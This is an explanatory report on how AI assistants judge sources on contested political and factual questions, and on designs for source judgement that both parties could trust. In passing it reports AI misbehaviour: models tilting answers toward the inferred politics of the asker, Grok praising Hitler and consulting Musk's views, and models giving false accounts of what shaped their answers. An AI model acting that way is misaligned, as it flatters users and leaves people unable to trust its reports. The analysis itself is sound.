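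The constitution compares Claude's role in politics to a judge's, a mediator's or a civil servant's. Claude should use neutral terms, represent several perspectives where people disagree, and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should hold back mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should give the answer plainly, even if some users won't welcome it.

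OpenAI's wording directs a model towards reliable sources, while Anthropic's directs it towards its own estimate of what is true. Anthropic's approach works better when an official body is wrong and the model can tell, but worse when the model weighs evidence badly. Many models weighed evidence badly in the experiments on repeated reports and professors' hints, though the strongest recent ones did much better.

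### What the system prompts add

Anthropic publishes dated versions of the main system prompts for its Claude apps. In those from late 2025, Anthropic tells Claude to treat a request to argue for a political position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, and to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics. These prompts contain little about choosing sources because Anthropic omits the search tool's instructions from the published text.

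Users have extracted some of the missing instructions. Claude 4's search instructions in May 2025 were to prefer original sources, such as peer-reviewed papers, government sites and company blogs, to sites that collect or retell other people's material, and to skip low-quality sources such as forums unless they were specifically relevant. This preference is much more concrete than anything in the constitution. It helps with copied reports by directing the model to the original, but it also favors a company's blog as a source on the company's own products, which the company has an interest in praising.

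xAI, the company behind Grok, has given its model more openly sceptical instructions, and has changed them several times:

- In February 2025, users found that Grok 3's prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the line.
- In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. The one for its replies on X told it to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.
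- In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another new line allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted that line from the X prompt within days, after Grok praised Hitler.
- Later that month, users noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. xAI then told it to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

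The February line excluded sources because of their conclusion, so no amount of evidence for that conclusion could have affected the answer. The July line on media bias is more defensible, since opinion columns do deserve some caution. But it doesn't specify how much to correct for bias or in which direction, and it singles out the media when posts on X and company statements can be just as slanted.

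It is unclear how much any of these lines changed Grok's choice of sources. In the experiments on news outlets, general instructions to avoid bias did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse.

### Conditions for selling to the US government

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool and doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

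The truth-seeking principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already tell their models. One of the order's examples of a biased answer is a model's refusal to accept misgendering someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes nearly the same question as a test case and lists "Yes" as the correct answer. Like the Spec, the order mentions reliable information without defining it, and doesn't rank agencies, academics and public opinion.

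The neutrality principle applies only to partisan or ideological judgments that developers encode intentionally, and it allows these if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A preference for left-leaning newspapers that arose by accident in training would therefore probably not violate it. A published rule to prefer peer-reviewed research probably would not either, although critics might consider it ideological in fields where most researchers lean left.

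The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as bias test results, but the guidance doesn't set a passing score. If an agency cancels a contract because the seller broke the principles and didn't fix the problem, the seller may have to pay for the model's removal. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would apply the principles to its own AI purchases.

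The rules cover only what the government buys, but companies often sell the same models to everyone. Under the rules, the government judges whether a model is truthful, but it is also a source whose claims the model has to judge. The truth-seeking principle means a model should report strong evidence against an agency's position, but a seller that fears losing a contract has a reason to train the model to be more agreeable. This risk doesn't depend on which party is in power, since a later administration could keep the wording and object to different answers.

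### Rules in China and the European Union

China regulates sources more directly. Since August 2023, public AI services there have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Those categories include material that undermines state power or the socialist system, so the filter selects partly for political conformity.

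These rules can contradict an American developer's. OpenAI uses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of a subject its models must not evade, but Chinese services generally refuse to discuss it.

The European Union has no comparable rule on political neutrality, but its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use an official template to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of text collected, though small companies list fewer. The list could help outsiders check whether newspapers of one political lean supplied more of the text, but it doesn't show how much weight a model gives each site.

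### A minimum-wage question under each set of rules

Suppose a user asks whether raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour would eliminate jobs. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, projected a loss of 1.4 million jobs. Academic economists disagree about how minimum wage increases affect employment. One well-known study of 138 state-level increases found almost no change in the number of low-wage jobs, while a review of American studies found that most estimated some loss. In a 2021 Pew survey, 62% of Americans supported the $15 minimum.

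Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model would probably present both bodies of research, cite the Budget Office as a reliable source and explain why the estimates differ. The survey shouldn't affect the answer about jobs, because people can support a higher minimum wage while expecting it to eliminate some jobs. The survey might affect the answer if the model interpreted "level of acceptance" as public support.

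Claude's constitution gives the model more room to draw a conclusion. If Claude judged that the newer studies were better designed, it could tell the user that job losses would probably be smaller than the official projection, and how confident it was. Under both companies' rules, a model asked whether Congress *should* raise the minimum wage would set out the arguments without picking a side.

Grok's July 2025 instruction to find sources representing all parties could lead it to cite a restaurant lobby that predicts large job losses and a union-funded think tank that predicts none. The user would learn what each side thinks. But if each group would predict the same thing whatever the truth, its prediction is no evidence about jobs. Citing both could make the question look more or less evenly balanced than the research does.

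All these answers would probably satisfy the federal order, which requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty. A follow-up question about whether minimum wages have narrowed the earnings gap between black and white workers could be harder. A good answer would discuss research finding that the 1966 extension of the federal minimum wage narrowed the gap. But the order lists "systemic racism" as an objectionable concept, so a cautious seller might train its model to avoid such findings. That would make the model less truthful, and so less compliant with the order's other principle.

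### The labs' tests of political even-handedness

Developers mostly test whether a model treats opposing political sides alike. Anthropic's method, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request from opposite sides, such as arguing for the Democratic and then the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

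Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The top four are too close to rank with confidence, especially when a Claude model is the grader. The models differed more clearly in how often they acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28%, although their scores for even-handedness were almost the same.

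Anthropic reported a 99% even-handedness score for the newer Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for this result. In its own test of 36 mirror-prompt pairs, an outside grader judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36. Even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test is too small to confirm or refute the 99%.

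OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing the model's own political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

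OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, 0.01% of all responses would be nearly 0.2% of the political ones. That rate is still low, but it includes only bias that a grader noticed.

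Neither test measures source choice directly. OpenAI left web search out because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. Anthropic's grader might detect that one essay has weaker evidence than the other, but the test doesn't record which outlets or studies the model relied on. A model could write two equally thorough essays on healthcare and still cite left-leaning newspapers in nearly every ordinary answer on the subject.

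Paired essays also can't test how a model handles questions where the evidence favours one side. If a user asks for the best case that vaccines cause autism and then for the best case that they don't, two equally convincing essays would be even-handed but misleading. The companies' rules against false balance require unequal answers to some pairs of questions, so a perfect score for even-handedness isn't always desirable.

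### Whether to defer to official bodies by default

A developer could simply tell a model to follow official bodies, although none of these documents does that. The model's behavior would be predictable, and outsiders could check whether it followed the rule. Agencies also have data that a model doesn't have access to, such as unpublished safety reports, and they employ people to read all the trials. A model that relies on its own judgment is easier to mislead with a few polished web pages, and its mistakes can reach millions of users at once.

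Even if a model is very accurate, a good agency is usually more likely to be right when the two disagree. Suppose the agency is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 90%, with independent errors. Only the agency is right on 9.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.10), and only the model is right on 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The agency is therefore right in 68% of their disagreements, so a model that always overruled it would be wrong about twice as often as right. A model that repeated the agency's position as settled fact would also be miscalibrated, because the agency is wrong in the other 32%.

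The main argument against the rule is that official positions can be wrong, or can change for reasons unrelated to evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, though some specialists already suspected that it was. The organisation later reversed its position. In November 2025, under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to describe the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not based on evidence. Large studies had repeatedly found no link, and medical societies protested. A model that always followed the agency would have changed its answer when the website changed, without any new study.

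By Goldman's test for agreement among experts, the new wording is almost worthless as evidence if a change of government would have produced it regardless of what the studies showed. Official bodies in different countries also contradict each other, so a model with a rule to defer to them still has to choose which one to follow.

A strong but adjustable default of deferring to government agencies seems better than a fixed rule or none. On most technical questions, such as a drug's maximum dose, a model should nearly always trust the agency's page over its own reasoning, because the agency knows more and has little political reason to distort the answer. The default should weaken when an agency contradicts a large body of research without new evidence, or when its position changes with its leadership. The model can then attribute the official position to the agency, describe what the studies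 found, and tell the user that the two conflict.

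## Designing source judgement that both political sides can trust

Treating official bodies as authoritative by default satisfies only the users who trust those bodies, and in the United States that trust now depends heavily on who is in power. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies had risen from 26% to 49% since 2024, while the share among Democrats had fallen from 72% to 41%.

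### Whom each party trusts

Democrats still trust most other established sources more than Republicans do. In the table below, the figures on scientists, journalists and news organisations come from Pew Research Center. Those on journalists are from its December 2025 survey, and those on news organisations are from *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). The figures on the mass media are Gallup's, as reported in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026). The figures on chatbots come from *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026).

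| Source | Republicans | Democrats | What counts as trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 65% | 90% | At least a fair amount of confidence |
| Local news organisations | 69% | 81% | A lot of or some trust |
| National news organisations | 50% | 73% | A lot of or some trust |
| Journalists | 25% | 61% | Confidence in them as a group |
| Mass media | 22% | 50% | A great deal or a fair amount |
| AI chatbots, on politics | about 10% | about 10% | Most of the time or just about always |

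Measured trust in news depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In September 2026, Pew found that half of Republicans had at least some trust in national news organisations, while Gallup found that fewer than a quarter trusted the mass media. Trust also changes quickly. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' trust in national news rose from 40% shortly before the 2024 election to 53% the following March, then fell to 44% within six months.

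People also distinguish between parts of the same institution. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) reports that the 1,650 adults surveyed had more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in the agencies' leaders. On specific topics, they also had more confidence in professional associations than in the agencies. An assistant that attributes a finding to "the government" therefore leaves out a distinction its users care about.

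AI chatbots are unusual because neither party trusts them. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), chatbots ranked last among 15 sources of information about the government, with only 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Only 9% thought a claim was very likely to be factual if an AI had verified it, compared with 49% if scientists had verified it and 60% if it was based on data. An assistant therefore doesn't start out trusted by one party and distrusted by the other, but its developer can't expect users to accept its choice of sources without justification.

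### How partisans rate model answers

American Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the 24 language models in one experiment favoured Democratic views. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people compared the models' anonymous answers on 30 political topics. Both parties considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

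Telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. A similar instruction had little effect when models chose between news articles. An assistant told to be neutral could therefore sound more neutral while still relying on the same outlets.

In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against their party. ChatGPT became less persuasive to members of either party when the researchers led them to believe it was biased against their party.

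In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any answer can please both sides. They took questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their default style, and GPT-5.4 also argued each side and wrote a balanced version with a paragraph for each. Then 7,434 Americans stated their positions and rated their approval of four answers each. The approval scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

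| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer in two steps. They discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they pick the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Grok's average scores show why the first step is needed. Its default answers were as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced ones more.

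Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the balanced answer lowered each side's approval by less than 10% on average. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side's view. One participant complained that school vouchers don't have two sides because their supporters are wrong.

The experiment was about values. Stray and colleagues deliberately avoided purely factual questions and didn't ask participants to check the answers' sources. The experiment shows that people who disagree can approve of the same answer, but not that they would approve of an accurate answer to a factual question they disagree about.

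### Being trusted and deserving trust

A source deserves trust on a subject if its claims there are usually right and it admits when it doesn't know. Whether people trust it is a separate question. After 2024, for example, Republicans' trust in federal agencies rose while Democrats' fell. Unless the two groups had different agencies in mind, at least one of them moved in the wrong direction, because the agencies' information can't have become both more and less accurate overall.

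A method for judging sources should pass two tests. Its ratings should predict which claims turn out to be right, and people on both sides should be willing to accept the method before they know which sources it will favour. Six designs are meant to pass one or both tests.

### Politically mixed panels

The simplest design is to have equal numbers of people from the left and right rate outlets, and to give each side the same weight. Some organisations use small panels of trained raters. Ad Fontes Media, a commercial ratings company, has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst score each article. Others have used large groups of ordinary people.

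The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the second approach in 2019, with nearly 2,000 Americans and 60 news sites. The sites were split equally between mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream sites less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other two kinds. With both parties weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

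That result looks better than it is, because fabricated sites make the task easier. Among the 27 American outlets that Wenzel Neves and colleagues studied, Republicans tended to put less trust in those rated higher for factual reporting. A mixed panel could probably keep an assistant from using invented news, but it may not be able to rank CNN, Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* by accuracy.

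Panels also penalise unfamiliar sources. Participants in Pennycook and Rand's study distrusted sites they hadn't heard of, which helped them reject fake ones. The same distrust would hurt a careful local newspaper or a specialist journal just as much. It would help to have raters read a random sample of articles with the sources' names removed, though this takes far more of their time.

Averaging the two sides' scores also hides disagreement between them. An outlet that gets 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right has the same 0.5 average as one that gets 0.5 from both, even though the first is a partisan favourite and both sides are lukewarm about the second.

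### Bridging

Bridging scores something by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the model X uses to decide which notes to show:

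predicted rating = μ + h + i + (f × g)

The baseline, μ, is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater term, h, adjusts for people who rate every note generously or harshly. The note term, i, measures how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The factors f and g represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. X shows a note publicly when i reaches 0.4.

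X's program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and the viewpoint factors emerge from who tends to agree with whom, without X asking anyone's party. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the factors' plus and minus signs are arbitrary and don't correspond to named political camps.

A small example shows why approval from one side doesn't raise the note term. Set the baseline at 0.5 and the rater terms at 0. Give raters in one camp a viewpoint of −1 and those in the other +1. Three notes then come out as follows:

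| Rating from camp −1 | Rating from camp +1 | Note term (i) | Note's viewpoint (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the note that only camp −1 likes, the viewpoint product explains the whole pattern by adding 0.5 to the prediction for raters in that camp and subtracting 0.5 for the others. A hundred more helpful ratings from camp −1 would leave the note term at 0, because the model already predicts those ratings exactly, and only approval from camp +1 can raise it.

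If nobody from camp +1 has rated the note, the ratings alone can't separate helpfulness from viewpoint. X's program then relies on penalties for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) lists these as 0.15 for the rater and note terms and 0.03 for the viewpoint factors. The program therefore penalizes explaining approval by helpfulness five times as heavily as explaining it by viewpoint. In the example, the note term gets only a sixth of the 0.5 above the baseline, or about 0.08.

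This caution delays notes. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), about a third of nearly 530,000 pending notes that passed X's other main checks were waiting only for more ratings of the same quality. An extra favourable rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower its note term. Delay matters because, in research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, while those attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

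To apply bridging to sources, a developer could ask people to rate a sample of each outlet's reports on one subject, such as immigration. The note term would become a source term for that outlet and subject. People seem to accept the results of bridging fairly well. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which users trusted widely endorsed notes more than the platform's own misinformation labels.

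But a source term doesn't measure accuracy. Before a model could use it as evidence, someone would have to check what share of claims from sources with a term of, say, 0.4 are right. Bridging can also miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X gives each viewpoint a single number to keep the model from fitting accidental patterns in the data. If people disagree about a war or a vaccine along another line, a note could win approval across the main divide and still be one-sided on that issue.

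### Track records by topic

An outlet's track record measures its accuracy more directly. Auditors would take a random sample of the outlet's claims on one subject and wait for events or better data to settle them. Budget forecasts, predicted court rulings and early casualty figures can all be checked this way. To detect slant, auditors should separately count errors that favour the left and errors that favour the right.

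Measuring an outlet's accuracy requires checking many claims. If an outlet gets 45 of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Reliably telling an outlet that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time takes nearly 700 claims from each, and that covers only one subject. Accuracy records also go out of date. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points in a year. We couldn't tell from an old audit whether that drop reflects a change in accuracy.

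When nobody has checked the answers, it is sometimes possible to estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Suppose three sources each make yes-or-no claims with independent errors. For each source, let *c* be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect source has *c* = 1 and a coin toss has *c* = 0. For any two of them:

2 × (share of claims on which A and B agree) − 1 = c(A) × c(B)

If A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of c(A):

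c(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So c(A) is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without anyone checking any claims.

In 2015, Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google applied a much more elaborate version to the web. *Knowledge-Based Trust* estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages from 2.8 billion extracted facts. Some popular gossip sites scored low, which suggests the method measured something other than popularity.

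The calculation fails badly if the sources copy each other. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time but always make the same claims. The method would then estimate B and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at only 66%. Outlets that share a political slant would cause a milder version of this error. The method also can't distinguish a group that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong, because both produce the same pattern of agreement. It therefore needs some claims with known answers and a way to detect copying.

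Rewarding people for agreement can also change what they report. In September 2022, X began tying users' right to write notes to whether their past ratings matched the final outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the smaller viewpoint group then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that the group's remaining members moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

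Some of this could be a real decline in partisanship. Elon Musk also bought the company weeks after the change, so a simple before-and-after comparison is risky. But existing raters of notes shifted more than newcomers, as one would expect if they were adapting to the rule. If they were, agreement rose because their ratings became less independent.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's generosity and the two viewpoints, then measures how much the rater's ratings scatter around the predictions. A rater's weight is 1 divided by the variance of this scatter, so someone with a variance of 0.04 counts four times as much as someone with 0.16. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight. The method predicted new ratings better than X's. But a rater can be consistently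 wrong, so the method is better at reducing noise and conformity than at testing whether a note is true.

### Judging the text before seeing the source

A model can rely less on reputation by assessing a text before seeing who wrote it. Software would first remove names, web addresses and other identifying details. The model would record how strongly the text supports a claim, then see the source and revise its rating if necessary. It would have to give a reason for any large revision, such as the source's history of inventing quotations or its financial interest in the claim.

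The calculation multiplies two likelihood ratios:

odds after = odds before × ratio from the text × ratio from the source, *given the text*

To avoid double counting, the model should give a source's name weight only for what it adds to the text. Suppose a study's methods are sound, so its text has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the text is four times as likely if the study's claim is true as if it is false. The journal's name alone would have a ratio of 3, mostly because the journal tends to publish sound studies. Once the model has read the methods, the name might add a factor of only 1.3. The probability that the claim is true then rises from 50% to 84%. Multiplying 4 by 3 would wrongly give 92%.

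Song and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both found that hiding names weakened the source preferences they measured, which gives the first step some support. Neither team tested the second step, so it is unclear whether a model would revise its judgement sensibly or return to its old preferences when it saw the name.

Hiding the source is also difficult, because models can recognise a famous paper or a newspaper's style. Some reports contain almost nothing to judge apart from the source. If a newspaper reports that two unnamed officials described a secret meeting, readers can judge the claim only by whether that newspaper's anonymous sources have been right before. The blind step is most useful for studies, data and arguments, where the text includes the evidence.

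Both parties have reason to accept this design because neither knows in advance whose articles will be rated highly. Auditors can also test it easily by swapping the names and checking whether the first judgement stays the same.

### Sources chosen by the user

Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences, and Einarsson and colleagues mention letting users limit which websites a query may draw on. Google already lets people mark preferred sources for its search results. The search software would have to enforce these choices, because listing trusted sites in the prompt had only a modest effect on what the Icelandic service cited.

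Letting people choose their own sources avoids having a company decide whom everyone should believe, but people may choose sources that tell them what they already think. The experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) offered people a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Choosing by politics did limited harm here because both bots labelled most headlines correctly, with the right-leaning one slightly less accurate, but real outlets differ much more in accuracy.

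Assistants may add to the problem by guessing the user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers shifted towards the apparent politics of the person asking, who was presented as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. A user who picks three conservative newspapers could get conservative articles and a more conservative reading of them. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that chatbots could split along ideological lines.

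A safer version would let users add any source but wouldn't let them hide strong contrary evidence. If someone's chosen outlets all report that a policy worked but the best study found that it didn't, the assistant would mention the study. Users could also choose sources by criteria instead of by name, such as whether an outlet publishes corrections or a study releases its data. Users would find it harder to choose criteria that lead to the conclusion they want than to choose named sources that do, at least before seeing the results.

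### Answers that give their reasons

An assistant can also explain its ranking of sources without changing it. For each disputed claim, it would state why it followed a source, who disagrees, and what evidence would change its conclusion. In the vitamin case, it could say that it followed the health agency because the agency's page describes several controlled trials, that a podcast host with a vitamin sponsor disagrees, and that it would reconsider if a large new trial found fewer colds.

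When AP-NORC asked Americans what matters in deciding whether information is factual, 71% said it was very or extremely important to have an explanation of how the information was gathered. For 63%, it was that important to include more than one viewpoint, and only 21% said the same about agreeing with the information. But people who choose a fact-checker that shares their politics probably care more about agreement than they tell pollsters.

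A more serious worry is that the explanation may be false, since models are poor at reporting what influenced their answers. An assistant could cite the trials when it had relied on the agency's name. Developers could base the explanation on the result of Zhou and colleagues' removal test, which reruns the question without the source. Running the test for every answer would take too much computation, but it is feasible for the few claims that users dispute most.

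The line about what evidence would change the conclusion is the easiest part to test, because researchers can supply that evidence and check whether the model changes its answer.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Two online encyclopaedias have tried very different ways of judging sources. Wikipedia is especially relevant because AI search engines cite it often.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors prefer independent sources with a reputation for checking facts. When they repeatedly argue about the same source, they hold a public discussion, and someone adds a summary of the outcome to a shared list. The list rates sources as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. A small group is "deprecated", which means editors should normally avoid them. Ratings can vary by topic. In recent years, editors have rated Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but generally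 reliable on other subjects. The *Daily Mail* is deprecated, and so are the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone.

Wikipedia's list of source ratings links every verdict to the arguments behind it, which makes it the most open large-scale system of source judgement in use. Anyone can join the discussions, but nothing ensures that the two political sides are equally represented. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues that the list effectively bans conservative media, and he has called for an end to source blacklists.

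*Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, a study by Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza, partly supports the critics. It found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news outlets in Wikipedia's citations, even after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability ratings. Errors in those ratings could make some of the remaining preference look like political bias when it isn't, but differences in accuracy alone don't easily explain the result.

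xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to what Musk considers a biased Wikipedia. Its Grok model writes or rewrites the articles, and readers can suggest changes but not make them. Grokipedia has no counterpart to Wikipedia's public list of source verdicts, with reasons that outsiders can read and challenge.

In *What Did Elon Change?*, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia launched. Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia's text, but articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more. It cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and dozens of its citations went to sites such as Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and Infowars, which is known for conspiracy theories.

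Using Wikipedia's list to judge its rival is partly circular, but Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with quality ratings from outside researchers. A count of links also can't show whether an article relied on Stormfront or only described it. Even so, these citations are hard to defend as a correction of political bias. A system that corrected Wikipedia's skew would cite more conservative sources that are accurate. Adding Infowars makes the encyclopaedia less reliable, even though it also makes the citations less left-leaning.

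Neither Wikipedia nor Grokipedia tests its judgements of sources on people from both political sides. Wikipedia could do so fairly easily, for example by asking a politically mixed panel to review a sample of its judgements with the outlets' names removed from the evidence. Grokipedia would first have to publish its judgements.

### Voter ID laws under two designs

A model searching for evidence on whether strict voter ID laws sharply reduce turnout among racial minorities in the United States might find a civil-rights group that says they do, a conservative think tank that says they don't, and three academic papers. In a 2017 *Journal of Politics* paper, Zoltan Hajnal and colleagues reported large drops in minority turnout. The next year, Justin Grimmer and colleagues replied in the same journal that the result came from problems in the survey data and disappeared under reasonable changes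 to the analysis. In 2021, Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons found no significant effect on any racial group's turnout, using nationwide voter records from 2008 to 2018.

Under bridging, raters from both camps score the sources' reports on elections. With the same simplified model as before and invented ratings, the results might be:

| Source | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Source term |
|---|---|---|---|
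| Civil-rights group | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conservative think tank | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| *Journal of Politics* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The model would rely on the journal instead of either advocate, and both sides could see why. But the journal published both the original finding and the reply, so the model couldn't use the journal's rating to choose between them. It would probably answer that researchers disagree, which is true of the first two papers but leaves out how the dispute developed.

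Under source-blind judging, the model reads the papers without names or journals. It can determine that the first result depends on unreliable turnout figures and that the third paper tracks far more voters over a longer period. It would conclude that strict ID laws probably had little effect on minority turnout on average. Revealing the sources would change little, though the finding would gain some weight because it goes against the politics of most political scientists. The advocates' reports would count only for any new evidence they contained.

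The second design gives the better answer, but some users on the left may see it as biased. The assistant can reduce that risk without softening the conclusion by explaining why the earlier result failed and adding that Cantoni and Pons also found no effect on fraud, which weakens a common argument for the laws. It can also say that good evidence of a large drop in turnout in states where many eligible voters lack ID would change the answer for those states.

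### When accuracy and acceptance conflict

No design can always satisfy both sides and stay accurate, because sometimes most people on one side believe something false. If one party's voters came to reject the studies that found no link between vaccines and autism, bridging would lower the ratings of the journals and agencies that report them, even though the evidence hadn't changed.

In the simplified model, an accurate source that gets 0.9 from one camp and 0.2 from the other has a source term of 0.05. A vaguer source that avoids the subject and gets 0.6 from both camps has a term of 0.1, so it ranks higher. Bridging therefore rewards sources for avoiding anything that would upset either side. On X, this usually means a note doesn't appear and the post stays uncorrected. An assistant that must give an answer would be worse off, because it would rely on the blander source.

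If half the country considers an accurate assistant hostile, it will persuade fewer people, and some will switch to one that flatters them. Stray and colleagues therefore see value in some AI models that both sides trust. Their standard of approval from both sides suits questions of value, such as whether to restrict abortion, because no source can settle those, but it would be the wrong target for the factual parts of such questions.

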